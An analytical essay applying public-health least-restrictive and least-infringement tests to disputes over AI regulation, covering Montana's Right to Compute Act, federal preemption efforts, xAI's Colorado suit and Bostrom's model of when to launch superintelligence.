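# Least-restrictive reasoning in disputes over AI regulation and AI risk

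## What a least-restrictive test asks and what it takes as given

A least-restrictive test is a rule for choosing, among options that reach a goal equally well, the one that limits liberty least. Public-health ethicists apply the rule to quarantines and vaccine mandates, and constitutional courts apply versions of it to statutes. In disputes over artificial intelligence, both opponents of regulation and advocates of restraint use it.

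A law might forbid a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to release a new model until an outside examiner has checked it for dangerous capabilities. Opponents can use the test to argue that if published safety reports and liability for damage would protect the public just as well, the law restricts developers unnecessarily. Defenders can apply the same test to the developer's decision to release an unexamined model. They can argue that the release exposes people to a risk of harm they have not agreed to bear, and that if people would get the same benefits from the model after an examination, the company should wait.

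### Incentives or detention

The standard example comes from tuberculosis control. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions a measure must meet before officials may override a value such as individual liberty for the sake of public health. The measure must probably work (effectiveness), and its benefits must outweigh what it infringes (proportionality). Officials must lack a less troubling way to reach the goal (necessity) and must keep the infringement as small as they can (least infringement). They should also explain the measure to the people it affects (public justification).

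Suppose a city wants every tuberculosis patient to finish treatment. It can offer patients incentives to keep taking the drugs, or it can detain them until the drugs have worked. Childress and colleagues hold that incentives have priority if all else is equal between the two policies. That condition fails if many patients take the incentive and still abandon treatment, because the two policies no longer reach the same goal. The example then gives no reason to rule out detention.

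Childress and colleagues put the burden of moral proof on whoever favours detention, but a good-faith belief that coercion is necessary, backed by reasons, will often meet it. Officials need not first try incentives and find that they fail. Ross Upshur's framework, also from 2002, is stricter. According to NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), a digest by a Canadian policy centre, officials may turn to more coercive methods only when less coercive ones have failed. Britain followed roughly that sequence in the Covid-19 pandemic. As Rainey and Giubilini recount in *Return to Status Quo Ante* (2020), the government first asked people to avoid certain kinds of social contact, and moved to compulsion when asking did not work. The drawback of trying the mild option first is that people go on infecting one another in the meantime.

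Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, count a measure as necessary when no equally effective alternative is less morally objectionable. They reject the stricter reading, on which a necessary measure is the only possible way to reach the goal. On that reading, neither incentives nor detention would be necessary when either would work, so officials could not act at all. On Allen and Selgelid's account, necessity and least infringement are a single condition that the framework lists twice. They suggest this may reflect the influence of the Siracusa Principles, a 1984 United Nations text on limits to civil and political rights that has separate clauses for the two. Some of the people who wrote the framework found the word "necessity" too strong. The condition's purpose was to stop officials from settling every question by effectiveness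 and net benefit alone.

### Liberty alone, or every moral cost

An infringement is an act or policy that needs justification because it sets back someone's liberty, rights or other moral claims. Writers differ on which of these claims to count. Lawrence Gostin and Upshur count only liberty, and the name "least-restrictive test" belongs to their version. Childress and colleagues count every kind of moral claim, including autonomy, privacy, fair distribution, promises, honesty and public trust. Kass (2001), in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health*, takes a similar approach, naming liberty, privacy, opportunity and justice. Childress and colleagues and Kass use a least-infringement test, which selects, from the options that work equally well, the one that infringes moral claims of all kinds the least.

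The two tests can disagree. Allen and Selgelid imagine a government that puts a 20% tax on large sugary drinks only in the poorest areas, where obesity is most common, and suppose that this would prevent as much obesity as a nationwide ban. Someone who counts only liberty will prefer the tax, because people can still buy the drinks, but someone who counts every moral cost may well prefer the ban, because the tax falls entirely on the poorest people. Allen and Selgelid find the second verdict plausible. They add that the liberty-only test follows from the broader one when the options tie on every other moral cost, but that the reverse does not hold.

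Writers use the term "least restrictive" loosely, so a reader has to check which burdens each writer counts. For instance, *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle* (Fumagalli, 2024) uses a name that suggests limits on liberty for Childress and colleagues' condition, which counts burdens of every kind.

The test can also bind parties other than governments. *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* extends the least-infringement condition to scientists, sponsors and oversight bodies as well as regulators. In its version, they should all design studies to keep moral incursions as low as scientific integrity allows. Applying the test to a company's decision to release a model requires an extension of this kind.

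Courts apply similar tests. In the United States, they use strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of constitutional review, when, for example, a law burdens a fundamental liberty. The government must then show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Childress and colleagues, who note the similarity to their own conditions, explain this requirement as strictly necessary methods and the least restrictive alternative. European courts review many restrictions of rights for proportionality. After accepting that a measure has a legitimate aim and can advance it, the court asks whether the measure is necessary. The measure fails if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim equally well. If it passes, its burdens must still be proportionate to its aim.

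### The formula and its four blanks

All these versions share a structure that fits on one line. Let X be the set of available options, E(x) the effectiveness of an option x, I(x) the infringement it involves, and e the target, meaning the level of protection or benefit that every option must reach before anyone compares them. The test is then:

minimise I(x) over all x in X, subject to E(x) ≥ e

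I(x) counts only restrictions of liberty in the liberty-only test, but every moral objection to x in the least-infringement test. In the tuberculosis case, X has two members, E(x) is the share of patients who finish treatment, both options reach e, and I(x) is lower for incentives. The calculation is trivial once someone has specified four things: whose claims count in I, where the target e lies, which options are in X, and the baseline for measuring an infringement.

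The usual reading of "restrictive" counts intrusions on rights and freedoms. Giubilini (2020) describes another in *Vaccination ethics*, on which a policy is more restrictive if it puts a higher risk of harm on the population, whatever it does to liberty. Under the liberty reading, the least restrictive vaccination programme is the least coercive one that achieves herd immunity, the level of immunity at which a disease stops spreading (about 95% of people for measles). Under the risk reading, it is the one that vaccinates no more people than herd immunity requires, because each vaccination carries a small risk. These may or may not be the same programme. In the AI case, the choice of reading determines whether I(x) counts only the claims of a developer who wants to release a model or also those of the people the model might harm.

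Even when the claims are settled, someone has to decide how to add them up. Fumagalli compares two equally effective ways to slow an infection: a mask rule for everyone on public transport, and forced isolation for a few infected people. The mask rule is more restrictive if one sums the restrictions over the whole population, but isolation is more restrictive if one looks only at the person each policy hits hardest. Fumagalli takes the second method to be right, and for masks and isolation that is hard to dispute. But the method oddly gives the same score to a policy that isolates one person and a policy that isolates ten thousand. The choice of method will also determine whether an AI rule that heavily burdens four or five companies ranks as more restrictive than one that lightly burdens every business that uses AI.

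Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes counting the choices that a policy removes from asking whether those choices had value. Byskov prefers the second approach. A ban on sugary drinks in public institutions removes a choice, but on this view it may hardly count as restrictive if buying such a drink there is not a valuable choice in itself.

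The result of a least-restrictive test depends on the target. If nudges and incentives would bring a population to herd immunity, compulsory vaccination fails the test. Giubilini notes that some people think herd immunity is the wrong goal, and that everyone ought to contribute to it as a matter of fairness. If the goal is for everyone to contribute, a programme that leaves 5% of people unvaccinated by choice misses the target, and compulsion may be the only option left, even though neither programme has become more or less restrictive. A planner who worries that vaccination rates will fall in later years can get a similar result by adding a safety margin to the target.

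A least-restrictive test ranks the available options but does not address why so few are available. If a government ignores a threat for months, coercion may be the only effective option left. *Cause for coercion* concludes that the government may still use coercion in this case but remains answerable for having made it "necessary".

X has to contain particular measures with their details filled in, because whole categories, such as taxes and bans, can't be reliably ranked. Allen and Selgelid point out that a tax of 1,000,000% would put the price of a soft drink at about $30,000, which would effectively ban it. The measures also have to be alternatives to one another. A quarantine keeps a disease from spreading, while a supply of medicines helps those who already have it, so a health department that chose only the less infringing of these would fail to meet one of its aims. Allen and Selgelid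 therefore confine the test to options that serve the same specific aim. This is a difficulty for the opponents of the pre-release law described above. Liability for damage partly serves to pay victims, which an examination does not do, and a legislature might reasonably want both.

An infringement is a setback relative to some baseline. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, drew up an "intervention ladder" that ranks health policies by how far they intrude on choice. Byskov's adaptation for infectious disease has eight rungs, from "do nothing or simply monitor the situation" at the bottom to the elimination of choice at the top. Putting inaction at the bottom makes it the baseline, so whatever happens to people when the state does not intervene does not count as a restriction. Rainey and Giubilini instead use the norms of ordinary life before the pandemic, which they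 think emergency powers exist to restore. The right baseline for AI is also disputed, and the least-restrictive formula does not help settle it.

### Why the options must be equally effective

Allen and Selgelid give invented figures for two ways to fight an infectious disease. An education campaign yields 10 units of benefit at a moral cost of 1, while quarantine yields 20 units at a cost of 10. Education gives more benefit per unit of cost (10 against 2), but quarantine gives slightly more net benefit (10 against 9). The least-infringement test selects neither, because the two are not equally effective. Choosing education because it infringes less would require deciding that quarantine's 10 extra units of benefit are worth less than its 9 extra units of cost. The test provides no way to make that comparison, which is a matter of proportionality.

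The formula gives an answer once the target, e, is set. If e is 10, both education and quarantine qualify, and the formula selects education because its moral burden is lower. If e is 20, only quarantine qualifies, at ten times the moral burden. Whoever sets the target therefore decides whether the benefit between 10 and 20 matters, and the formula then only picks the least burdensome option that meets the target.

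Writers differ on whether the milder policy must work equally well. Joel Feinberg's version, as *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* quotes it, supports a criminal prohibition when probably no other means is "equally effective at no greater cost to other values". Kass gives the milder option priority so long as benefits are "not significantly reduced". Her wording is easier to use, because two real policies almost never perform identically, but it leaves open how large a loss is significant. Byskov goes further, describing people who take freedoms into account as likely to prefer awareness campaigns to a ban on sugary drinks even where campaigns work less well. That preference may be defensible, but it is a judgment that liberty outweighs health, so it lacks the near-automatic authority the test has when both policies work equally well.

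The condition also explains why a least-restrictive argument must distinguish two kinds of loss. An infringement cost is a moral loss caused by carrying out an option, such as the freedom a quarantined person loses. A foregone benefit is a good that people lose, or get later, because someone did not carry out an option. In Allen and Selgelid's example, a city that chooses education over quarantine foregoes 10 units of benefit. Only infringement costs enter I(x). Choosing between equally effective options foregoes no public-health benefit, so the test can ignore foregone benefits there. The test goes wrong if someone still ignores them when the options are not equally effective. In a dispute over trans-fat bans, critics counted the deaths that would occur during a delay against the milder policies. Allen and Selgelid agree that such deaths matter but deny that this particular test can count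 them.

In practice, people often do not know whether the options are equally effective. Allen and Selgelid concede that the test gives no guidance then, and they object to the habit of rejecting a restrictive measure because education *might* work just as well. They think people who make this claim should provide evidence, just as people who propose the restriction should. Fumagalli similarly argues against a standing presumption for the least restrictive policy. Criminal courts demand more proof for conviction than for acquittal because punishing an innocent person is normally worse than letting a guilty one go, but he sees no comparable reason to think that protecting freedom always matters more than protecting people from infection. Allen and Selgelid suggest replacing the pass-or-fail test with an assessment of how effective and proportionate a policy is and how far it limits moral drawbacks,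 so that the assessment can also reflect degrees of confidence in the evidence.

This ignorance is extreme for an AI rule that no one has tried. An opponent of the pre-release examination has to estimate how much harm liability and published reports would prevent, and a defender has to estimate what the examiner would catch. The test can rank the two policies only if those estimates are close to equal.

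## The view that regulation infringes developers' liberty

Opponents of AI regulation often begin from a right to build and use software. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told a New Hampshire legislative committee that free speech, innovation and property ownership are now closely linked to a right to use technology. People who train a model use computers that they own or rent, and they or their customers use the result to write, draw and argue. A state that forbids training or sets conditions on it backs the rule with penalties. On this view, anyone who wants to coerce others must justify it, partly by showing that nothing milder would work. This is the least-restrictive test with the liberty of developers and users as the only entry in I(x).

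The argument depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) holds that most AI applications "should be considered innocent until proven guilty", especially those that involve speech. He makes an exception for a few uses, such as autonomous military technology. He calls the approach "permissionless innovation" and cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, in support. Under this approach, developers may experiment without asking for approval, and lawmakers should hold off on precautionary rules until they have clear proof of a risk.

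Inserra treats restrictions by companies differently. He attacks Google for a version of its Gemini model that almost always refused to make pictures of white people, and he thinks the big companies' content policies are too strict in general. But he accepts that Google may sell whatever model it likes, because a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor more easily than anyone can escape a law. He argues that regulation also makes competitors less likely to exist, since established companies can afford compliance costs that keep newcomers out. He also fears that governments will write their own views about misinformation and hate speech into the rules.

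### From existing law to licensing

Neither Inserra nor NetChoice explicitly ranks policies, but Inserra's preferences imply a rough order. The least restrictive step is to enforce existing laws. Fraud laws still apply to a scammer who uses AI, and agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already claim authority over AI products. Public education about AI is about as mild. Next come social norms, voluntary codes of conduct and certification by private bodies. Government support for technical standards, which Senators Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn proposed in 2024, is slightly more restrictive. Inserra objects strongly to a framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require licences, prescribe audits and make companies liable for various harms. Outright bans are the most restrictive. NetChoice adds that the most restrictive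 options may differ little, because compliance costs can turn a set of safety requirements into a "de facto" ban, whatever the legislature intended.

The ranking is plausible, but an advocate also has to show that the less restrictive measures protect people as well as the more restrictive ones. Inserra's best evidence concerns faults that users can see. Someone who finds a chatbot biased can switch to another, so competition may well correct the problem without a law. Competition does much less for people harmed by someone else's use of a model, because the victim is not the customer. Criminal law covers that case, though mostly after the harm has happened. Inserra partly concedes the point, since he thinks companies should stop their models from giving out instructions for biological weapons, but he would leave this to the companies. He also admits that voluntary measures will sometimes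 go wrong, and replies that the market can correct such mistakes, which is a good reply when the mistakes can be undone.

NetChoice objects instead to the target, accusing regulators of demanding "the unrealistic elimination of all risk". If the target is zero risk, a ban may be the only option that meets it, in which case the ban passes the least-restrictive test. An opponent of regulation therefore has to argue for a less demanding target before the test can help their case, and a right to compute does not provide that argument.

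### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) put the liberty argument into law. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately. In the act's findings, legislators interpreted the state constitution's clauses on property and free expression as including a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. In the preamble, they also acknowledged warnings from technology industry leaders that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

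The central clause, section 3, applies to government actions that restrict private ownership of computational resources or their use "for lawful purposes". Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, and "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the government. The clause also describes the restrictions as infringing citizens' rights to property and free expression. A court could read this to mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, as the findings suggest, or that the test applies only once a challenger has shown that a particular restriction does.

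The definitions in Montana's act make the clause very broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, with no limit on size, so a laptop gets the same protection as a data centre that trains frontier models. Government actions include any "test" or "permit", which would cover a Montana law requiring an outside examination before release. But the act binds only state and local government and, under section 6, does not affect federal law, so Congress could require the same examination without meeting Montana's standard.

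Montana's definition of a compelling interest includes the least-restrictive test. The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public" and one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". This is an odd place for the test, because courts that apply strict scrutiny normally judge the goal and the means separately. Under Montana's definition, a goal stops being compelling if a milder measure would reach it, so the definition makes sense only in relation to a particular measure. Stopping fraud, for example, is a compelling reason for a rule if nothing milder than that rule would stop it. The word "achieved" is also vague. A court would have to decide whether the milder measure must work equally well or only tolerably well, and the outcome could easily depend on that.

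Legislators named four compelling interests and left the list open:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by an AI system develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances that physical data centres create

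The list includes neither catastrophic misuse of a model nor a developer's loss of control over one. The state could still cite either, but would have to persuade a court that an unlisted interest is compelling. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature would have made this easier in one respect, because it defined the permitted interest as one "in public health or safety".

The act imposes one duty of its own, which applies when an AI system that makes or substantially influences consequential decisions controls critical infrastructure. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The earlier draft also required the operator to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Dropping that requirement made the law less restrictive but probably also less protective, since a written policy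 does not guarantee that anyone can switch the system off. Because the two versions were not equally effective, a least-restrictive test could not have been used to choose between them.

The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions to it. It would have more lasting force only if Montana's courts agreed that the state constitution already contains the right.

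The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers nearly the same text to other states. Its *Right to Compute Act* keeps the definition of a compelling interest and the four examples but omits the infrastructure duty. The New Hampshire bill that NetChoice supported failed in 2026. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists a Senate vote on 14 May and a final status of "interim study", meaning legislators set it aside for further examination.

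### The "minimally burdensome" standard

President Trump used a similar-sounding phrase in a December 2025 executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy in place of separate state laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws but spare state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own purchase and use of AI.

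In March 2026, the administration sent Congress its recommendations, which call for preempting state laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026) and repeat the phrase "minimally burdensome national standard". On frontier models, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for possible concerns, partly by consulting developers. That recommendation places no direct duty on developers.

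"Minimally burdensome" is weaker than a least-restrictive test, which works only when there is a target to meet. Trump's order mentions protecting children and communities but sets no level of protection, and its stated policy goal is American "global AI dominance". Without a target, the least burdensome standard is no standard at all. The White House does not propose that, so it must be weighing burdens against benefits in some unspecified way. "Undue" is looser still, because a burden can be justified overall even when a milder measure would work. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could challenge a Montana permit under the Right to Compute Act, but could not use the order to challenge a federal rule as more than minimally burdensome.

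The vagueness also lets officials object to mild measures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans. It would also have required incident reports to a state office within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there after clearing a House committee without dissent. Publishing a plan and reporting incidents are among the lighter duties a state can impose. Someone objecting on least-restrictive grounds would have to name a lighter measure that informed the public equally well.

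The administration has a better argument in the number of state laws. A duty that is light in one state becomes heavier when fifty states each write their own version. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some requirements also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the group's head, gave the example of online safety laws that require age verification while restricting the personal information a company could use for it. These burdens are real, but they support a single national rule, which could be strict.

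### xAI's suit against Colorado

Trump's order singles out a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also asks the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If a model's output counts as its developer's speech, a state that makes the developer alter that output interferes with expression as well as commerce.

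Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in federal court on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing the law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked enforcement entirely three days after that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the suits, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

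xAI got most of what it wanted, but the case is weak evidence for the liberty argument. The attorney general had already agreed to a pause when the court acted, and no judge decided whether the original law restricted speech or whether a milder law would have protected people equally well. Whether the replacement removed an infringement or withdrew a protection depends on the baseline.

### Preemption in Congress

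Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. In March 2026, shortly before the White House published its recommendations, Senator Blackburn circulated a draft bill that would displace conflicting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft. It would have preempted for three years state rules aimed at the development of AI models, but left in place general laws and rules on the use of AI.

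Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would place national duties, including independent audits and incident reports, on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original version would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, an arrangement called floor preemption. The midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes.

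The two versions differ over e. The original bill would set the level of protection nationally on the subjects it covers, so states could not require more of developers. A floor would let each state raise the level, and companies may then face the varied duties that preemption was meant to end. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers argued for one standard that companies could follow everywhere. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed broad preemption and warned that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Neither argument depends on a least-restrictive test.

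### Is training a frontier model a weighty freedom?

The liberty case assumes that a limit on training very large models is as serious as other limits on property and speech. Byskov's distinction between quantitative and qualitative readings of freedom gives a reason to doubt this. On the quantitative reading, which he links to libertarian writers, having more options is valuable whatever they are, because autonomy consists in choosing. A patient who may see family and friends is, on this reading, freer than one who may see only family. In response, Byskov cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found it odd to call a choice among "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" options as free as a choice among three excellent ones. Byskov adds that the freedom to care for one's children matters more than a choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid.

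Byskov would therefore look at how a rule affects valuable capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something, such as being healthy, getting an education or taking part in politics. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is an opportunity for a handful of companies, and it hardly seems necessary for a decent life. A company also has no life to direct, so the argument from autonomy does not apply to it directly. On Byskov's view, some interventions increase freedom. A subsidy can make vaccination a real option for people who could not afford it, and a rule against biased hiring software might likewise give some applicants a real chance at a job.

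Defenders can reply that people exercise many of their freedoms through companies. A licensing scheme for printing presses, for example, would burden a newspaper's writers and readers as well as its owner. NetChoice and Inserra both include users in their case, and Inserra points out that AI helps people learn, translate and put their views into words. The qualitative reading would probably count all of these as valuable. Letting officials decide which freedoms matter is also dangerous, since officials who dislike a technology may conclude that its uses are worthless. This worry is fair, because Byskov concedes that his reading needs a separate theory of which capabilities are valuable, and he allows the answer to vary with people's circumstances.

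I think the reply succeeds against some rules and not others.

The reply is strong against a rule on what a chatbot may say about politics, or one that stops people from running a model on their own computers. It is weaker against a requirement that outsiders examine the few largest models before release. Users keep everything they already have, and they get the new model later if it passes. The delay may disadvantage them, but that is a different complaint from a loss of liberty. The company still has an interest in releasing a product on its own schedule, which is worth something but does not much resemble freedom of expression. However, Byskov does not think that quantity is irrelevant, so many small restrictions could still add up to a serious one.

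### What "lawful purposes" assumes

Montana's act protects computing only "for lawful purposes". "Lawful" is surely better read as lawful apart from the restriction under challenge, because the act includes laws among the government actions it limits. Read literally, the phrase would exempt any restriction that became law from the act's test, and the act would do almost nothing. For example, if the state made it a crime to release a frontier model without an examination, releasing an unexamined model would be unlawful, so the act would not protect it.

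Even on that reading, some other body of law has to settle what people may do with their computers, and the legislature was selective about which limits it accepted. Section 5 preserves patent, copyright and trade secret law, although copyright stops people from using their own machines in many ways. The fourth named interest accepts nuisance law, which limits what the owner of a data centre may inflict on the neighbours. The act accommodates both of these state-enforced limits on the use of property, but a new limit on exposing strangers to a dangerous model would have to pass the full test. An advocate of restraint can answer that owning property never included a freedom to endanger other people, in which case the examination takes away no liberty that the developer had.

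Defenders of the act can say that these older laws are familiar and grew largely out of actual disputes, while an AI rule may anticipate harms that nobody has proved. That is a reasonable argument for being more cautious about new rules than old ones, but it is a claim about evidence and does not follow from a right to property or expression. Inserra's comparison with criminal guilt does not connect the argument to those rights either, because an examination before release does not punish anyone.

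The word "purposes" causes a further difficulty, because the act distinguishes uses by what the owner is trying to do, while much of the concern about frontier models is about harm their developers do not intend. A developer who wants to sell a useful assistant has a lawful purpose, even if others can easily use the model to attack a hospital's computers.

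## The view that regulation harms people by delaying benefits

A rule that delays an AI system can harm people who have no wish to own or train one. Suppose an outside review of a new frontier model takes six months, and the model would have helped researchers find a treatment for a lethal disease. Patients who die in those six months lose far more than the developer does. This argument does not depend on a right to compute. It applies even when a company voluntarily holds a model back, because patients still die although nobody's liberty is restricted. It is narrower than the liberty argument in one respect, because it offers little defence of AI products that do not save lives.

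### Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that any slowing of AI will cost lives because AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI would have prevented them but someone stopped it from existing.

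This view is partly plausible. If driving software has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, a law that keeps it off the roads for a year leads to more deaths. But "any" is too strong, since some AI systems save no one and others may kill people.

Murder also requires more than a preventable death. An investor who funds a video game instead of a drug company leaves some patients untreated, but people don't call that murder. Andreessen's charge has some force against an official who knowingly keeps a working cure from patients, but much less against one who tries to prevent other deaths by delaying a general-purpose model whose medical uses are uncertain.

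### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make AI catastrophe a serious subject, offers a far more careful version. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He thinks developing AI is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because a patient who declines the surgery dies of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

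His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

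(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Superintelligence would raise life expectancy for any risk x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk that still raised life expectancy would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom claims only that a launch at a 97% risk would not shorten the average life, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also gives reasons for caution. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that extra centuries are worth less to them than the first few decades. People may also care less about years in the distant future. If they discount future years at 3% annually, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44% under his formulas.

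### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 45%. Someone who waits has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, on Bostrom's assumptions, and if they live, a 55% chance of surviving the launch. Their chance of reaching the new era is about 54%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch, so waiting is better. If the risk is already 10%, another year of research lowers it only to 9%. The chance of reaching the new era is then about 89% with waiting and 90% with an immediate launch, so launching immediately is better.

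Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies a stopping rule. People should wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach P but not P itself. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, P is about 19%, so on these assumptions people alive today should accept about a 19% chance that everyone dies.

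The best waiting times vary widely with the inputs:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Yearly cut in that risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 0% | None | Never launch |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

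When research is slow, waiting achieves little, so an immediate launch can be the better choice. But if future years are discounted, the centuries at stake count for less, and it can be better to wait decades even though research is just as slow.

The model's death rate is also too high. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the people alive. The model overstates the harm of a short delay because much of the world's population is young, and most of its deaths are decades away. With the actual rate in the stopping rule, the acceptable risk at 10% yearly progress falls from about 19% to about 6%. If the starting risk is 20%, people should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing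 for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers, but a difference this large would justify very different laws.

### When a pause helps most

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system becomes ready to deploy, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at an annual rate of 70% for less than four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. When the starting risk is 20%, the best pause at this stage ranges from none to 1.3 years. He calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

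He also models safety tests, which riskier systems are more likely to fail. People can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 1.3 years to 3.2 in another. The expected benefit to people alive today rises in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4%.

Bostrom's paper is hard to use against a pre-release examination, because the examination is a short delay at the stage where he thinks delay is most useful, and it produces the information his testing model depends on. His case for speed is much stronger against a law that stops companies from training models.

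Bostrom thinks a law that allowed deployment only after a system met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that legislators would struggle to write precise enough criteria. He worries that bad rules could produce paperwork without safety or push the work towards less careful developers, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. He prefers the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that requires no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. This is also the less restrictive option, but he notes that the current lead is only a few months, so a voluntary pause may be too short to provide the same protection as a law.

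### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are already alive. If everyone dies, it counts the years those people would lose but not the lives of the generations who would have followed. He says he has left a wider analysis for later and would not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics.

Even modest concern for later generations changes the results considerably. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, a small sacrifice, and by the model's formulas the chance of catastrophe at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Bostrom replied to similar criticism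 that governments care little about people who may exist in the far future and spend far more on those alive now. That is true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether any exist.

Other critics object to how the model treats living people. Jan Kulveit, in the same discussion, argued that people want things that a count of healthy years omits, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. He added that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes and makes a social planner the decision-maker. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

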